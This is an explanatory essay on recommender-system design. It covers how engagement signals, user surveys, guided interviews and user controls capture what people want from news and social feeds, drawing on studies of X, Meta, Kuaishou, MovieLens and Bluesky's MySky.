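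This is good evidence that the choice of target matters. It also counts against dismissing impulsive preferences, since people enjoyed the scandal more and both models beat random selection on every measure. The study provides weaker evidence about welfare. Participants read a single article and said how they felt about it, and some may have felt better off after reading about pensions because they thought they should.

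Impulse is only one reason people's behaviour differs from what they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) review evidence that inattention, habit and time pressure may also contribute. In their own study, 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a service that rates news sites, considers unreliable. The researchers excluded four people because they showed no gap, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. Such clicks are also not always lapses, since a careful reader may open a dubious post because she doubts it.

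### Anger, replies and the For You feed

Anger is a particular problem for engagement-based ranking because angry people are often very active. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. A survey measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as general standards of what is good or bad. Because the values are general, researchers can ask about them in the abstract and then look for them in particular posts (*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 2025).

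A browser extension collected each participant's Following feed (posts from accounts the person follows) and their For You feed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed. They compared the results with each person's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if there is no relationship.

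Posts from followed accounts fitted users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking favoured correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The ranking promoted values such as tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted caring and concern for nature. A For You feed could still contain plenty that the user agreed with, because the negative correlation describes which posts X promoted from a pool that already suited the user.

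The researchers then looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the extension had collected their feeds.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Following, liking and reposting fitted users' values, but replying did not. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the senior author Michael Bernstein says that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms mistake all of this engagement for "a kind of desire".

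Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, but under X's 2023 weights one reply counted as much as 27 likes. If 100 actions consisted of 7 replies and 93 likes, the replies would add 94.5 points to a score and the likes 46.5. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which a user argues with a post, X predicts more replies to similar posts and shows the user those posts, and the user argues again.

The evidence for the misalignment is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. A preregistered replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The results for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* are also consistent with the misalignment. However, the analysis of participants' own engagement used 961 actions by 149 people, so the finding about replies probably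 rests on a few dozen replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the loop still needs a causal test.

The difference between the parties also has several possible explanations. Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike, or X may carry more right-wing content, which would fit the finding that the most popular posts across the platform matched Republicans' values better. Epstein declined to choose between such explanations in an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

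X has changed its ranking since 2024. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in response to the study that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to attract attention. He also said that the company had multiplied the value of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15 the previous month, and that this cut ragebait roughly tenfold. His account supports the researchers' suspicion about replies, but it doesn't come from an experiment that outsiders can check.

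A feed should not simply match its users' values, because, as Epstein warned in the same interview, this could produce "value echo chambers". A well-argued post in favour of the bus closures might offend Nora's values and still be what a deliberative recommender ought to show her. But rewarding replies favours posts that provoke her, whether or not they contain an argument.

### Questions to ask about a signal

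Designers can examine each behavioural signal separately, so they rarely have to accept or reject the data as a whole. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several of the tests below.

- What else could the user have chosen? Designers need a record of what was on the screen and in what order. Shuffling a few items now and then helps to separate the appeal of an article from the advantage of its position.

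- Which motives could produce the same action? Reading a sample of replies will show how many are quarrels. Long viewing times on dubious posts may come from people checking the claims, and designers can ask a few of them.

- Are users more satisfied when the signal is higher? Surveys are too small to replace behavioural data but large enough to test it. In the example where p is 0.9, Nora's average welfare rises with session length up to nine items, then falls, and is negative from 22 items onwards. A survey that found this pattern would suggest content that is valuable but too moreish. Designers can also ask people how long they meant to stay. They should not try to minimise regret alone, because someone who never opens the app has nothing to regret.

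- What happens when something interrupts the user? If many people leave as soon as a suggested break appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. Autoplay offers a similar test. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

- Do people come back? A change that lengthens sessions while fewer people open the app may be making the product worse, even though the average session looks better.

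- How much does the signal count, and for whom? Designers can multiply how often people take an action by its weight in the score, then repeat the calculation for different groups. In the example based on X's 2023 weights, this would have shown that replies were 7% of the actions and supplied two-thirds of the points.

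## Asking users what they want to be shown

The platform can't tell from Nora's click on the bus report why she clicked, so it could ask her, but it would have to choose a question. It could ask whether the report was worth her time, how much local news she would like, or what a good news feed should contain. She might honestly answer "not really" to the first, "a little" to the second and "whatever people need to know before a vote" to the third. All of these are stated preferences, and the platform would build a different feed from each.

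Elicitation methods also differ in how much work they demand of users and in how they tend to go wrong.

| Method | Typical question | Effort for the user | Typical bias | Best use of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one item | Was this video worth your time? | One tap | Few people answer, and many give high marks | Predicting how users would rate other items |
| Dividing a budget | How would you split ten coins between these kinds of post? | A few minutes | People favour respectable choices | Setting target shares for kinds of content |
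| Values questionnaire | How much do you care about tradition? | A few minutes | The designer's list limits the answers | Comparing a feed with its users' values |
| Curating a feed | Which posts should appear, and in what order? | About 20 minutes for 15 posts | The choice depends on the posts supplied | Learning how people trade one value against another |
| Guided interview | What should this feed do for you? | A series of typed answers | The interviewer's suggestions shape the answers | Writing a description that software can use for ranking |

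### Rating one item at a time

Large platforms' user surveys mostly ask a single question about a single item. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a one-day workshop for 18 people from platforms and research institutions in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Five of the seven platforms represented were already using such surveys.

Because survey answers are scarce, platforms train models on them to predict how other users would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. Several platforms also found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

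Surveys have one clear advantage over engagement data because the platform decides whom to ask. A small minority of users often produces most of the likes and replies, but a random survey is as likely to go to someone who only reads as to someone who replies constantly.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking people whether a post made them angry and whether it would make other people angry, and similar differences between asking whether they liked a post and whether it was "good for the world". On five-point scales, it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5, because people consider almost anything tolerable "worth your time". YouTube once responded by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

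A company that controls the wording of a survey question has some control over the result. Several platforms tried out questions until they found ones whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. According to former employees, Facebook chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. This can be a reasonable way to bring a public-interest value into the ranking. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could also search for an innocuous question to justify a controversial change it had already decided to make.

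Asking users what benefits them personally can also serve a public value. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer its "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Diversity is harder to reach this way because it is a property of the whole list. Nora could give top marks to ten posts in a row by the same councillor, and her ratings would not show that she had heard only one side. A platform that wants to know about variety has to ask users about the feed as a whole. In 2023, YouTube let viewers tick what was wrong with their home page, and one option was that it had too few videos from new topics or channels. Questions about overall satisfaction are less useful to designers because most ranking changes shift the answers too little for any but the largest platforms to detect.

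### What platforms have asked since

YouTube still lists satisfaction surveys among its recommendation signals and tells users that the surveys help it understand more than watch time. Other companies have published more detail.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey shown in randomly chosen sessions on Facebook's short-video feed. Viewers answer "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta first used the answers to test its existing rules for guessing people's interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers raised this figure to 63.2%. It also identified 66.1% of the videos that viewers considered a match, up from 45.4% under the rules.

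Meta now modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are unsurprising because Meta had trained the model to predict answers to this survey. The rise in engagement is more informative because it suggests that a platform can act on what users say they want without losing business. However, matching people's interests more closely could easily narrow their feeds, and Meta says it still has to improve the diversity of its recommendations.

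The Chinese video platform Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with the current video and lets them answer "Uncertain", so that nobody has to guess. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that viewers respond less than 2% of the time:

0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001

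Kuaishou therefore receives fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watched 100 videos a day would answer less than once every 100 days. The platform has to predict that person's satisfaction almost entirely from other people's answers and from behaviour.

Li and colleagues checked whether the answers were meaningful by comparing them with what viewers did. People who said they were satisfied had engaged with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people had engaged less. This agreement is some evidence that the answers are meaningful, but the most useful answers are those that contradict behaviour, because a survey that always matched it would add no information. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as an approximation of true satisfaction and measures how far a ranking based on behavioural predictions departs from them.

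In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested how much the choice of question matters. They put three questions to users of a video feed in 18 countries, then checked whether the answers to each question improved a model that used people's past behaviour and other data to predict who would come back the next day.

| Survey question added to the model | Answers | Correct predictions |
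|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| Was the video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Does it match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a reliable difference. It also helped for people with little recorded activity, raising the chance that the model ranked a returning user above a non-returning one from 63% to 70%.

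The researchers designed this question to predict whether users would return, so its success is no reason to think that it measures users' wishes better than the other questions do. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user who kept scrolling on impulse could truthfully answer "very likely" and still wish the app were less gripping. The answer takes the form of a stated preference but is mostly a forecast of behaviour. When Meta added predicted answers to its ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by just 0.03%, while "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. Users probably liked the feed slightly better, but the trial was too short to show whether they were better off.

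### Dividing ten coins

In late 2024, Kim and colleagues studied young Americans using a method from economics that gives people a fixed budget, so they have to choose. Ratings don't reveal what people would give up, because someone can give every video five stars.

Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The researchers classed four of the posts as low quality: one from an untrustworthy outlet, one from a conspiracy page and two from hyper-partisan pages, one on each side of politics. The other four came from a trustworthy outlet, a fact-checker and two science publications.

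Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They had to use all ten coins. The researchers counted a gap if someone had engaged with a low-quality kind of post in the first task but gave that kind one coin or none in the second.

Suppose Nora took part. This allocation is invented.

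| Kind of post | What Nora did in the one-minute feed | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy outlet | Scrolled past | 3 |
| Untrustworthy outlet | Liked | 1 |
| Fact-checker | Scrolled past | 2 |
| Conspiracy page | Commented | 0 |
| Pro-Democrat page | Scrolled past | 0 |
| Pro-Republican page | Scrolled past | 0 |
| Science (first post) | Liked | 2 |
| Science (second post) | Scrolled past | 2 |

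Two of her three reactions went to low-quality posts, but only one of her ten coins did. Under the rule she has two gaps, one for the untrustworthy outlet and one for the conspiracy page. Her neglect of the trustworthy outlet, which got the most coins, is not a gap because the rule covers only low-quality posts that people engage with but don't want.

The first gap would disappear if Nora moved one coin from the trustworthy outlet to the untrustworthy one. The second gap might not be a lapse, since her comment could have been a correction. Each task also had only one conspiracy post, so she may have been reacting to a particular headline.

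The threshold is also rather generous. Ten coins shared equally among eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone with no preferences would have to give six of the posts a single coin. If that person had liked a low-quality post, they could easily be counted as wanting to avoid it. The researchers also used the rule to choose whom they could interview, leaving out anyone without a gap.

Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality posts, although they had not engaged with those posts significantly more.

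Coins are useful to a designer because they convert directly into proportions. Nora's allocation could mean a feed with 30% trustworthy news and 40% science. But because she has to spend all ten coins, she can't indicate that she would like less of everything. Her allocation also doesn't show why she wants so much science.

### Questionnaires on values

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask users about the reasons for their preferences, as Epstein and colleagues did with a 19-value survey in their study of X. Each person's answers apply to every post they might see, so they don't have to rate thousands of posts. Researchers can also use the answers to compare people who use different feeds or speak different languages.

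Some of the studies reviewed by Kim and colleagues gave people a fixed list of qualities, such as accuracy and divisiveness, and asked which ones platforms should promote. The answers are easy to compare, but people can't choose anything that isn't on the list. Other studies let people describe what they want in their own words, which produces a wider range of answers that are harder to interpret. For example, a person who asks for "better news" may want news that is more accurate, more cheerful or more local.

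Knowing a user's general values also doesn't settle the hardest ranking decisions. If Nora says she values both tradition and fairness, an engineer still won't know where to rank a post that defends an old bus route to the detriment of a poorer district. Someone must first decide which values the post expresses, and then how much each should count when they conflict.

### Building a feed for somebody else

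When people arrange actual posts, they have to make these decisions themselves. After the coin task, Kim and colleagues interviewed their 20 participants for about an hour each. Eight were Democrats, four were Republicans and the rest were independents or had other affiliations.

Each participant chose one of three imaginary people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They first described the values that should guide this person's ideal feed. Then they decided which of 15 posts to include and in what order, explaining their choices aloud. Four posts carried labels such as "Your friend liked". Finally, participants compared their feed with one that ranked the posts by how much engagement they had originally received on Facebook.

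Six values came up repeatedly, and participants discussed balance and accuracy the most. One participant put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader would not get just one kind of content. Eleven people mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, nine wanted the feed to be informative, seven wanted it to be relevant and five wanted it to be entertaining. Participants also wanted to avoid inflammatory or upsetting posts.

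These values sometimes conflicted. One participant hesitated over a post that seemed factually accurate but likely to increase hostility between the parties. Another accepted some entertainment but not people "throwing insults back and forth". Participants also moved posts up when a friend of the imaginary person had liked them. This made their choices more like those of an engagement-based feed than their stated values would suggest.

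The finished feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top than the engagement ranking did. They were less similar to the engagement ranking, measured by rank-biased overlap, than randomly generated feeds were. They contained a similar mix of left-wing and right-wing sources, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that following stated preferences does not have to create echo chambers.

That conclusion is encouraging, but the study gives it only limited support. The researchers had put a mixture of political views into the 15 posts, so anyone who used most of them would produce a fairly mixed feed. More importantly, participants were choosing for someone else. The earlier Twitter study, which suggested that stated preferences could reinforce echo chambers, had asked people what they themselves wanted to see. People may believe that a young conservative should read both sides without wanting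 to do so themselves.

The imaginary reader was meant to reduce participants' temptation to give flattering answers. It also led them to judge what a good feed should contain, so their answers are weaker evidence of personal taste and better evidence of the public values that young adults might support.

Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they approached the task as a social media company would, and one of them explained that the goal was to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable, so they ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. A platform would learn more about these two participants' values by asking about them directly than by having them pick posts, because their choices contradicted those values.

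Participants were generally more satisfied with their own feeds than with a ranking by raw popularity, which was not tailored to the imaginary reader. This comparison was not very demanding, since real platforms personalise their feeds.

### Interviews that help people describe a feed

Kim and colleagues set aside 23 minutes for arranging 15 posts, and nobody could do that for every post on a platform. A written description is more practical because language models can now apply it to any number of posts. But people often leave out things that matter to them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "articulation gap". People want custom feeds but fail to foresee the choices involved in making one.

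They relate the problem to two findings from psychology. People tend to think they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step, and they tend to plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong. A person who asks for "sports news" may be imagining their own team's results and may not think to exclude sports they find boring.

The researchers' solution is an interview conducted by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5. It has three stages.

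1. **Purpose.** The interviewer asks what the feed should do for the user, such as alerting them to events or helping them relax.
2. **Topics.** It asks about borderline subjects. Someone who wants science may love astronomy and dislike anything about human biology.
3. **Qualities.** It asks about tone, depth, framing and other features that make a post welcome or unwelcome.

The questions come one at a time, with examples suited to the earlier answers. After each answer, users rate the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model then writes a detailed description, which users can correct before the software builds the feed.

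Nora might begin by asking for "a bit of local politics". The interviewer could ask which city she means, whether she wants decisions or gossip, and whether she prefers short updates or long reports. Her first two answers would probably make the software more likely to show her the bus report. But if she said she preferred short updates and rated this as essential, the software might exclude the report for being too long.

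Popowski and colleagues tested the method with 400 Americans. Participants first chose a type of feed and described it in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to an interview or to written prompts to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. The second group was a control, since people might describe their feed better on a second attempt even without an interview.

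The software applied each description to up to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. It discarded irrelevant posts and rated the rest. Participants saw the top 20 posts from both of their feeds side by side in random order, rated each post and said which feed they preferred.

| How participants wrote the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the feed from their first description |
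|---|---|---|---|
| Guided interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written prompts | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview produced a reliable improvement, but the written prompts did not. People who were interviewed liked 56% of the posts in their new feed, compared with 50% in the feed based on their first description. The share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. Many of those who received written prompts hardly changed their descriptions, and some could not tell their two feeds apart.

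Specific questions often drew out details that participants had left out. One participant had asked for scores and news about "different sports" and got a feed full of football (soccer). When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the participant named three American leagues and mixed martial arts. Another wanted news about "my community" but had not said where that was.

The interview took longer than the written prompts, but participants did not find it more mentally demanding. They felt slightly less frustrated and more successful. They also gave lower ratings, even to the posts in their original feeds. The researchers suggest that the questions made participants think more carefully about what they wanted.

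The 29% who preferred their first feed deserve as much attention as the 48%. Many of them complained that the interview had made the feed repetitive or too narrow. Each additional preference excludes more posts, so when the supply is limited, the software may have to fill the remaining places with poor ones. One person who wanted *Star Wars* posts got more of them from the first, simpler description. A few participants received no posts at all. Although the feeds were shown in random order, people could still have recognised the one they had worked harder on and judged it more kindly.

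Another reason the system is poorly suited to exposure diversity is that it scores posts individually, so it can't balance the whole feed on request. If Nora asked for arguments on both sides of the bus plan, it could give high scores to well-argued posts that all oppose the closures. Popowski and colleagues recognise this limit and warn that people could use custom feeds to avoid news altogether. They suggest that an interviewer might offer some "nutritious" options, such as informative posts with little partisan hostility.

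Such suggestions could strongly influence participants, who often repeated the interviewer's examples and sometimes copied and pasted them. The researchers conclude that people form some of their preferences during the conversation, so an interviewer who kept mentioning local news would probably find more demand for it. Whether the interviewer is helping people reflect or steering their answers depends largely on how easily they can reject a suggestion.

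### How answers mislead, and how to check them

To discourage answers meant to look good, Kim and colleagues never labelled posts as low-quality during the coin task and used imaginary readers. A platform can estimate the size of the problem by asking a random half of its users about themselves and the other half about "people like you". If the two halves give similar answers about gardening but very different ones about celebrity gossip, some people are probably not answering frankly. This would not be conclusive, because people may sincerely think their own taste is better than their neighbours'.

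**Non-response.** The people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Imagine that a platform questions 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional ones. Forty frequent users answer and 32 are satisfied, while ten occasional users answer and 4 are satisfied. The raw result is 36 out of 50, or 72%. But frequent users were four times as likely to reply, so each occasional user's answer should count four times as much:

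(32 + 4 × 4) / (40 + 4 × 10) = 48/80 = 60%

Bakhshi and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, with weights based on age, region, activity and time on the platform. But weighting can correct only for differences the platform has recorded. If annoyed users of every age close the survey, the result will still be too favourable. One check is to compare respondents with non-respondents on something left out of the weights, such as how many accounts they blocked that week. Another is to offer a small random group of non-respondents a reward for answering, then see whether their answers differ.

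Designers should also check who is never asked. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that they judge something they have seen. This excludes people who leave immediately. If the newspaper posted its bus report as a video and Nora skipped it after two seconds, the survey would miss her opinion, however high the response rate. Meta's three-question study avoided this problem by including skipped videos.

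A user's description of what they want to see can sound clear and still fail to predict what they like. A platform can test it by asking the user to rate a few new posts, including some that the description would exclude. If the user likes half of the excluded posts, the description is too narrow. If they dislike half of the included ones, it probably leaves something out. It also helps to tell users how many available posts meet their conditions before they add another, and to accept "not sure" as an answer. Otherwise, a casual reply to a question the user never cared about can become a strict rule.

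Popowski and colleagues tested their feeds in a single session, so the 48% who preferred the interview version might have felt differently a month later. One young adult in the study by Kim and colleagues said that people might be "feeling liberal" on some days and something else on others. A platform can repeat its question to one random group after a day and to another after a month. If the answers change as much after a day as after a month, the question is probably unreliable and needs rewriting. If they change much more after a month, people's interests have changed, and the platform should ask again or let old answers expire. Nora's request for news about the bus routes may be out of date by Friday, while her wish for one local story a day could last for years.

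## Giving users controls over their recommendations

When a user says in a survey that she would like a little local politics in her recommendations, the platform still decides how much her answer should count. User controls are meant to reduce this discretion. *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (Harambam et al., 2019) groups controls by the stage at which the user steps in.

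Input controls let users change what the software assumes about them. For example, a user who sees gossip and football listed in her profile could add local politics. Process controls let users adjust the algorithm's weights or switch to another algorithm. Output controls let users rearrange or filter a list the software has already made, for example by moving political stories to the top.

An output control has an immediate, visible effect, but it can't bring up the bus report if the software never put it on the list. An input control can influence which posts the software gathers, but Nora can't easily tell how much weight her request was given compared with a year of scrolling past posts about the council.

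### A prototype for Dutch news readers

In February 2019, Harambam and colleagues showed a prototype news site to 21 Dutch readers in four focus groups. The participants, aged 20 to 65, came from a publisher's reader panel and a university's student panel. The site had editors' headlines on the left and nine personal recommendations on the right. The researchers filled the articles with placeholder text so that participants would discuss the controls rather than the news.

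To control the input, readers could see how much of their reading had gone to politics, sport and entertainment, and move a slider for each. To control the output, they could reorder the list with similar sliders. To control the process, they could choose one of six algorithms. Three were presented as characters, and three had technical descriptions: one favoured articles popular with similar readers (collaborative filtering), one favoured topics the reader had read about before, and one was random.

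- **The Explorer** offered "news from unexplored territories". It put the articles that dissimilar readers had read most at the top.
- **The Diplomat** offered news from the other ideological side. It alternated between the favourites of similar and dissimilar readers.
- **The Wizard** offered surprises by putting the articles in random order.

The table applies three of the algorithms to invented numbers for Nora.

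| Article | Similar readers | Dissimilar readers | Place under collaborative filtering | Place under the Explorer | Place under the Diplomat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity divorce | 20 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Gardening tips | 15 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Football result | 9 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Bus report | 2 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

One click moves the bus report from last place to first. The Diplomat, however, could not do everything in its description, because the prototype compared people's reading histories and had no information about their opinions. Two opponents of the bus closures would count as dissimilar if one mostly read about football and the other about gardening. One participant asked how the Diplomat would know their political leaning. The Wizard used the same random procedure as the plain random option, but one participant hoped it would find an excellent review of a political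 film for someone interested in politics.

Choosing an algorithm was popular, largely because it took one click. Some people found the characters inviting, while others found them vague and preferred the technical descriptions. One participant felt that somebody else was still deciding what counted as "broad" news. Participants also disagreed about the option to read what similar people read. One thought it could be dangerous because it would increase polarisation. Another replied that people would at least be choosing their bubble instead of being pushed into it unknowingly.

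Participants also liked seeing their reading history. One wanted to check it for bias, and another thought it would help them avoid getting lost in gossip. Someone who felt they should read more about art liked being able to enter that goal in the settings. These comments somewhat support the idea that people, on reflection, want more variety than their clicks suggest, although participants may have wanted to sound well read in a group discussion.

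The sliders caused more confusion. People couldn't tell whether turning politics all the way down would override a history full of political content. They found a choice of only three topics too crude, but one person warned that too many sliders would put people off. The output filter was the least popular control because it seemed to duplicate the input sliders and changed only the order of the list.

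Some participants distrusted the idea of user controls. One said such controls would give only an illusion of transparency while the company went on collecting data for advertisers. Most were less critical, and several said their view depended on the company.

This study helps show what people might want from a control and what might confuse them, but it is weak evidence that they would use one. The researchers demonstrated the controls on a big screen, so participants didn't have to find a menu or remember that it existed. The articles were placeholders, so participants couldn't find out whether the Explorer's articles would interest them. Some participants already had strong feelings about the subject, and the study was not designed to measure how common any opinion was.

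The participants expected to use the controls only occasionally. Two said they would choose an algorithm when they sat down to read the news or on a Saturday afternoon. Another said opening a menu every time would be "one click too far".

### What film fans did with a choice of algorithms

Better evidence about how people use such controls comes from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) analysed logs of real visits to study what people did when a new version of the site let them switch algorithms.

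About 25% of users tried switching between recommendation algorithms. Most of them switched only a few times before settling on one. The most common final choice was matrix factorisation, which predicts a user's ratings from patterns in everybody's ratings. A method that looks for films similar to those the user has liked was nearly as popular. Far fewer people chose an algorithm that ranked films by their average rating, without personalisation. The algorithms produced measurably different lists, but those differences did not directly predict which algorithm a user would choose.

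A quarter is a large share for an optional setting, and a similar setting on a news feed would probably get less use. People visit MovieLens to rate films and find new ones, so they have more reason to care about the algorithm than someone checking a news feed. The habit of settling on one option also matters for news, because if Nora picks an algorithm in a quiet week and never changes it, it will still shape her feed in the week of the vote.

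The experiment gives no reason to think that people would choose unfamiliar news. None of the algorithms was built to serve a public-interest value, and users clearly preferred the personalised ones.

### The controls available in late 2026

Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed* reported at the time that "Show more" raised a post's ranking score only temporarily. Large language models have since made it practical to accept requests in users' own words.

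Threads, Meta's text-based network, launched "Dear Algo" in February 2026. Users make requests in public posts, such as "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts". "Your Algo", which followed in June, lets them make requests privately (Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026)). Users can set a request to last one, three or seven days.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people the topics it predicts will interest them most and lets them ask for more or less of each. It started with short videos in December 2025 and expanded to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026. Users can tap a topic to see example videos, as Social Media Today reported when the tool reached all American users.

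Facebook has a tool of the same name. Since October 2026, people have been able to type a request as well as add or remove topics, and Facebook may ask what they disliked after they press "Not interested" (Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). When someone adds an interest, Meta gives it extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). Facebook also combines written requests with its other signals, so a request alone doesn't determine what it recommends.

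TikTok's "Manage Topics" has a slider for each of several broad subjects, such as sport, travel and current affairs. TikTok's keyword filters cover related words, so blocking "remodeling" also blocks "renovation".

| Control | What users can ask for | Closest thing to a request for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Threads: Your Algo | More or less of a topic, in their own words | Naming an unfamiliar topic |
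| Instagram: Your Algorithm | More or less of the topics on a list | Adding an unfamiliar topic |
| Facebook: Your Algorithm | Topics on a list, or a written request | Adding a topic or describing the mix |
| TikTok: Manage Topics | More or less of a broad subject, or no posts with certain words | Raising a neglected subject |
| MySky on Bluesky | A different mix of sources, ranking weights and penalties | Penalising repeated authors and topics |

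MySky gives users much more power over the process than the others do. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built it for Bluesky, where anyone can create a feed for others to use. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows a settings panel that follows the stages of an ordinary recommender.

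The panel first lets users set how much weight each source of posts gets. In one screenshot, 30% of the weight goes to accounts the user follows, 20% to posts those accounts liked, 25% to authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% to popular posts. Increasing one share reduces the others. Users also choose how far back the feed goes, from a few hours to a week.

MySky then scores each post for predicted engagement and for how constructive it is. The constructiveness score rises with signs of reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and falls with scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity (Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*). The two scores have equal weight unless the user changes the weights.

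Suppose the joke about the mayor scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while the bus report scores 0.3 and 0.9. If MySky adds the weighted scores, the default weights of 0.5 each give the joke 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 and the report 0.60, so the report ranks higher. If Nora changes the weights to 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for constructiveness, the joke gets 0.74 and the report 0.36, so the joke ranks higher. She can also open a "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel, which shows where a post came from and how each part of the ranking affected its position.

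Bluesky users have other choices of feed. Attie, an app that was invite-only when it launched in March 2026, builds a feed from a plain-language description (The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026)). A popular independent feed recommends posts that people with similar likes have liked. It had about 72,000 users in April, and its creator ran it from a gaming PC in his living room (Willison's *Serving the For You feed* (2026)). Its popularity suggests that people who are free to choose any algorithm may well choose one that learns from engagement.

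### Asking for variety

Most of these controls treat a preference as a list of topics. Nora can widen her feed by adding local politics, but only if she notices it is missing. She can't use a topic list to ask for both sides of the bus plan, because posts for and against the closures have the same topic.

She could write the request in her own words on Facebook. But if the software scores posts one at a time, as it did for the feeds built from guided interviews, it can't balance the two sides.

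MySky's penalties do apply to the list as a whole. The penalty for repeated authors would stop one councillor from filling Nora's feed, but the feed could still contain ten authors who all oppose the closures. The penalty for repeated topics would increase the variety of topics but could reduce the variety of viewpoints. If an article against the closures came first, the penalty would push down the next article about buses, which might be the only one in favour.

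The constructiveness setting doesn't ask for opposing views either, since a post can be respectful and well reasoned and still agree entirely with Nora. Tech and Social Cohesion imagines a future system that might accept a request for "thoughtful arguments from people outside my usual circle". In September 2026, AT Protocol's *MySky* listed a feature for scoring posts against a written description as "coming soon".

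### How many people use controls

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes existing controls as limited and underused but gives no usage figures, which companies rarely publish. Meta's engineers wrote in 2022 that the "Show more" and "Show less" buttons supplied far fewer data points than likes and other interactions, which generate billions of examples. This is weak evidence of how many people had tried the buttons, because a person could like twenty posts a day and press "Show less" once a month.

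The figures for MySky are also hard to interpret. It had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026 (Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*), but this includes everyone who used the feed, some of whom may never have opened the settings.

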